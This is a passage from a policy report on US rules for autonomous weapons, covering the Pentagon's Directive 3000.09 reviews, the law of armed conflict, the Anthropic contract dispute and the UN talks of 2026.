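GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff said they had to assess more programmes, some outside their expertise, and Military Times reports particular gaps in electronic warfare, which testers need to understand to judge whether a battery will work under jamming. The office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 weapons programmes on a faster development route, and staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would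 reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case of this.

In 2026 the office also removed its annual reports from public view, although the law requires it to publish the ones it sends to Congress. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) recounts an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable for detailed test data, but the office could withhold sensitive details and still disclose whether a weapon passed. Without the reports, outside engineers will find it much harder to notice when a fault from one year's tests reappears in the next.

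## What law and policy require before a system is used

Under Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy, senior officials must consider test results before the US military can field certain autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict also applies to every attack, with or without AI. Governments at the United Nations (UN) have recently agreed to draft rules specifically for autonomous weapons.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

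The Department of Defense directive works as a series of questions about a planned system:

1. Does the directive cover it? Mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones and munitions that an operator steers by hand fall outside it. So does software that is not itself a weapon, such as a program that proposes targets.
2. Can it select and attack targets by itself in any of its modes? If not, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.
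3. If it can, is it exempt? A weapon under an operator's supervision is exempt if it defends a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against urgent or saturation attacks, or if it defends deployed drones. In each case it must target equipment, not people. Non-lethal methods such as jamming are also exempt when the target is equipment.
4. Does an earlier approval still cover it? A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved.

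Any other autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
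|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations of the system, its displays and its training confirm that they can |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
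| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The invented battery would be exempt from the three officials' review, so they would never have to ask about the airliners flying past. The programme would still have to record the reason for the exemption, test the battery and obtain a legal review. A regional commander would need the officials' approval before using the battery's automatic mode for something outside the exemption, such as hunting aircraft far from the base.

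In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The directive's requirements for testing and legal review still seem to apply after a waiver, because the waiver clause does not mention the sections that contain them. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, part of the U.S. Congress' annual defence act, requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver, with the reason, within 30 days, so a weapon could be in combat for a month before Congress learns of the waiver.

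The public learns less than Congress does about autonomous weapon reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop for every attack. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person can meet this standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That misdescribes the text and is inconsistent with Patriot's use in automatic mode.

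Some evidence suggests that programmes don't always follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which the directive incorporates. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit in which GAO surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The ten projects included decision-support tools, and some were at an early stage, so the answers don't show that any weapon in service broke the directive.

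### The overdue update

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon had not issued a new version by the end of September, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a Thousand Cuts"). It does not appear to have published one since. The 2023 text therefore still seems to apply in early December, and it is not yet clear what the update will change.

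The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. It also blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force. An update could keep the senior review or greatly shorten it and still follow these instructions.

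A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' use of their own judgement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had argued in March that the Pentagon's January AI memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgement. But the Post still described that requirement as current in September, so the memo seems to have left the directive intact.

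Congress could take part of the decision away from the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The bill would write the senior review into law. It would also require autonomous weapons to have a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Failures and near misses would be recorded in a central database, and such a database might have helped the army notice that Patriot's errors kept recurring. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and makes the testing office responsible for checking them, though the Pentagon had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

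The military is expanding its drone forces. A new headquarters for them should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The April targeting doctrine

The directive governs weapons. Joint targeting doctrine describes how American forces choose what to attack, so it also covers decision-support software such as Maven. The military has not published the April 2026 revision, so the public knows it only through Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV.

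A new chapter on the future anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions under human monitoring. It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This forecast does not authorise any weapon, but planners and manufacturers may read it as a guide to what the military will want to buy.

The doctrine also tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply any. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use. Warning people about over-reliance probably does little by itself, as Skitka's experiments suggest. The doctrine also suggests using AI to corroborate a target by comparing data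 from several platforms, which is more practical, provided the platforms don't all draw on the same old record.

### What the law asks of an attacker

Governments agree that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The law does not specify a step at which a person must press a button, but its four main duties affect where designers and commanders should place control points.

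The duty of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, so correctly identifying the target is crucial. A commander who knows that an air-defense battery's software confuses slow missiles with airliners would struggle to justify letting the software tell them apart. A much safer rule is to let the software classify an object as a missile only if it is flying faster than any airliner can.

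Under the duty of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are near a target, but the advantage depends on the commander's plan and may change within an hour. For example, destroying a bridge may give a large advantage while enemy tanks are approaching it but very little once they have crossed. Either a person has to weigh the harm against the advantage shortly before the attack, or the commander has to set limits so tight that any attack within them would be proportionate. Such limits are much easier to set for a missile battery in closed airspace than for a drone that will search a town for three hours.

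Attackers must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to verify a target, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel an attack if they learn that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel is a reason to include a late control point, such as an abort command.

The duty to verify targets creates a particular difficulty for weapons that find their own. Sari (2026) divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and singling out the particular person or object. Sari argues that nobody can complete verification when activating such a weapon, because the duty concerns the actual target and the weapon has not yet found one. The machine then has to do the rest, unless an operator can still step in. Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may ever decide a target's legal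 status.

The word "feasible" allows for short deadlines, but it also applies to planning. With seven seconds left, the battery's crew cannot call air traffic control, but their commander may have been able to close the air route an hour earlier. A lack of time at the end doesn't excuse skipping that step. The officers who approved the Minab target were not facing an incoming missile that would have limited what was feasible.

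The fourth duty is to review new weapons before using them. The main treaty on the subject, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's directive requires a legal review when the military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Reviewers can attach conditions, such as approving the battery's automatic mode only in closed airspace.

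A hurried legal review may not produce useful conditions. The September counter-drone memo called for reviews generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The November correction changed how the Pentagon handles those reviews. Ten days may be enough for a familiar jammer, but a classifier whose behaviour changes with each update would need more work.

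### Judgement, control and ten seconds

American officials left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined on purpose. In a 2016 statement to the UN, cited by Just Security, the United States explained that the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. This is the best argument for the standard, because a rule strict enough for a drone over a town could leave a warship defenceless against missiles. The United States and Russia also argue that existing law is sufficient.

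Human Rights Watch and other campaigners want "meaningful human control". Their strongest argument is that the law places duties on people, and a commander who releases a weapon hours before it picks a target may be unable to foresee the attack or fairly be held responsible for it. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum, so officials can approve almost any arrangement.

Ramos argues from a soldier's perspective for more human control in towns. Soldiers there use context and behaviour to infer whether a figure in a second-storey window is hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. He argues that AI cannot replace this judgement at all. AI is improving quickly, and his argument does not need such a strong claim, because a military should in any case demand proof from realistic tests before relying on a machine in towns.

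The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ban on targeting people is relatively easy to apply, since an inspector can ask what the weapon is designed to target. The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because every weapon sometimes fails and someone would have to decide how much uncertainty is too much.

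Suppose a missile approaches the hypothetical battery at about 550 m/s, leaving the crew ten seconds to approve a shot. In that time an operator can check the track's speed and glance at the transponder receiver. The American standard would allow this approval, and would probably also allow automatic fire within limits set by the commander.

Whether the battery is under meaningful human control depends on what the phrase means. Ten seconds is probably too short for an informed decision about each shot. If limits set beforehand also count as control, the commander exercises it by closing the air route and permitting automatic fire for one hour. The same battery could then meet both standards.

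They differ more clearly in two other invented cases. In one, a staff gives each reviewer ten seconds to approve a building that software has proposed as a target. In the other, a gun on a base's perimeter fires at approaching people unless a guard stops it within ten seconds.

| Case | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Meaningful human control" | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and fast missile | Probably acceptable, without senior review | Acceptable if limits set beforehand count | Probably allowed, within limits |
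| Buildings proposed by software | The directive does not cover the software | Fails, because the reviewer can check almost nothing | Does not cover it, because a person selects the target |
| Perimeter gun | Needs senior review, which could approve it | Probably fails | Banned |

The review of buildings is the worst of these cases for human control, because the staff chose the ten-second limit themselves. Yet neither the directive's review nor the Red Cross's proposed ban covers it. The duty to take feasible precautions does apply, because the staff could have taken longer. CSIS would close part of this gap by treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, but the directive's definitions would still have to address how long a reviewer gets.

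### Anthropic's limits by contract

AP reports that Anthropic sought assurances in its Pentagon contract that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans, while Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The two positions differ greatly because American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic sued. The designation is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

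Courts have reached different results under two laws. A federal court in California ruled against one designation, finding it to be retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the other.

The government is reasonably concerned that a supplier could disable software during an operation. The June memorandum responds by requiring contracts, or other means, to prevent any company from blocking, degrading or secretly modifying an AI system that troops depend on. It also orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

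A supplier can refuse a use in advance even if it can't switch anything off later. Anthropic's best argument is that a model's maker may know its weaknesses better than the buyer does, and that the company considers current models too unreliable to choose targets alone. The government's best reply is that elected officials and commanders, not a contractor, should decide how the country fights. The rulings on the designations don't settle whether the models are reliable enough, which still has to be determined by testing, whoever has the right to decide.

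### The UN decision of 21 November

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In early September, a group of government experts finished three years of work on a draft. According to the Washington Post's sources, cited by RTVI, American and Russian diplomats removed several provisions in about the last 15 hours. These would have required autonomous weapons to work predictably and reliably, users to consider ethics, and a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

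The Post relied on three unnamed people familiar with closed talks, but Le Poidevin of Reuters also cited two diplomatic sources who described late American and Russian deletions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down" but notes that a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules.

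The United States understandably opposed requiring a human check before every strike. Read literally, that requirement would prohibit automatic fire at the 850 m/s missile, because no crew could approve the shot in time. The drafters could have solved this with an exception for defence against incoming munitions. It is harder to see a good reason for deleting the requirement for predictability and reliability, because the Pentagon's own directive requires weapons to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments".

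At the treaty's review conference on 21 November, governments gave the experts two years to draft an international instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or voluntary. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The Red Cross had wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

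In October, 163 states backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough. Nearly 100 countries then pushed for binding rules at the conference, but decisions under the treaty require unanimous agreement, and the United States, Russia and Israel objected. The same objections could block a binding protocol in 2028.

Unanimity has the advantage that the main producers of these weapons would have agreed to any rules adopted. Supporters of a ban could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did in 1997 to prohibit anti-personnel landmines. That treaty took effect, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.
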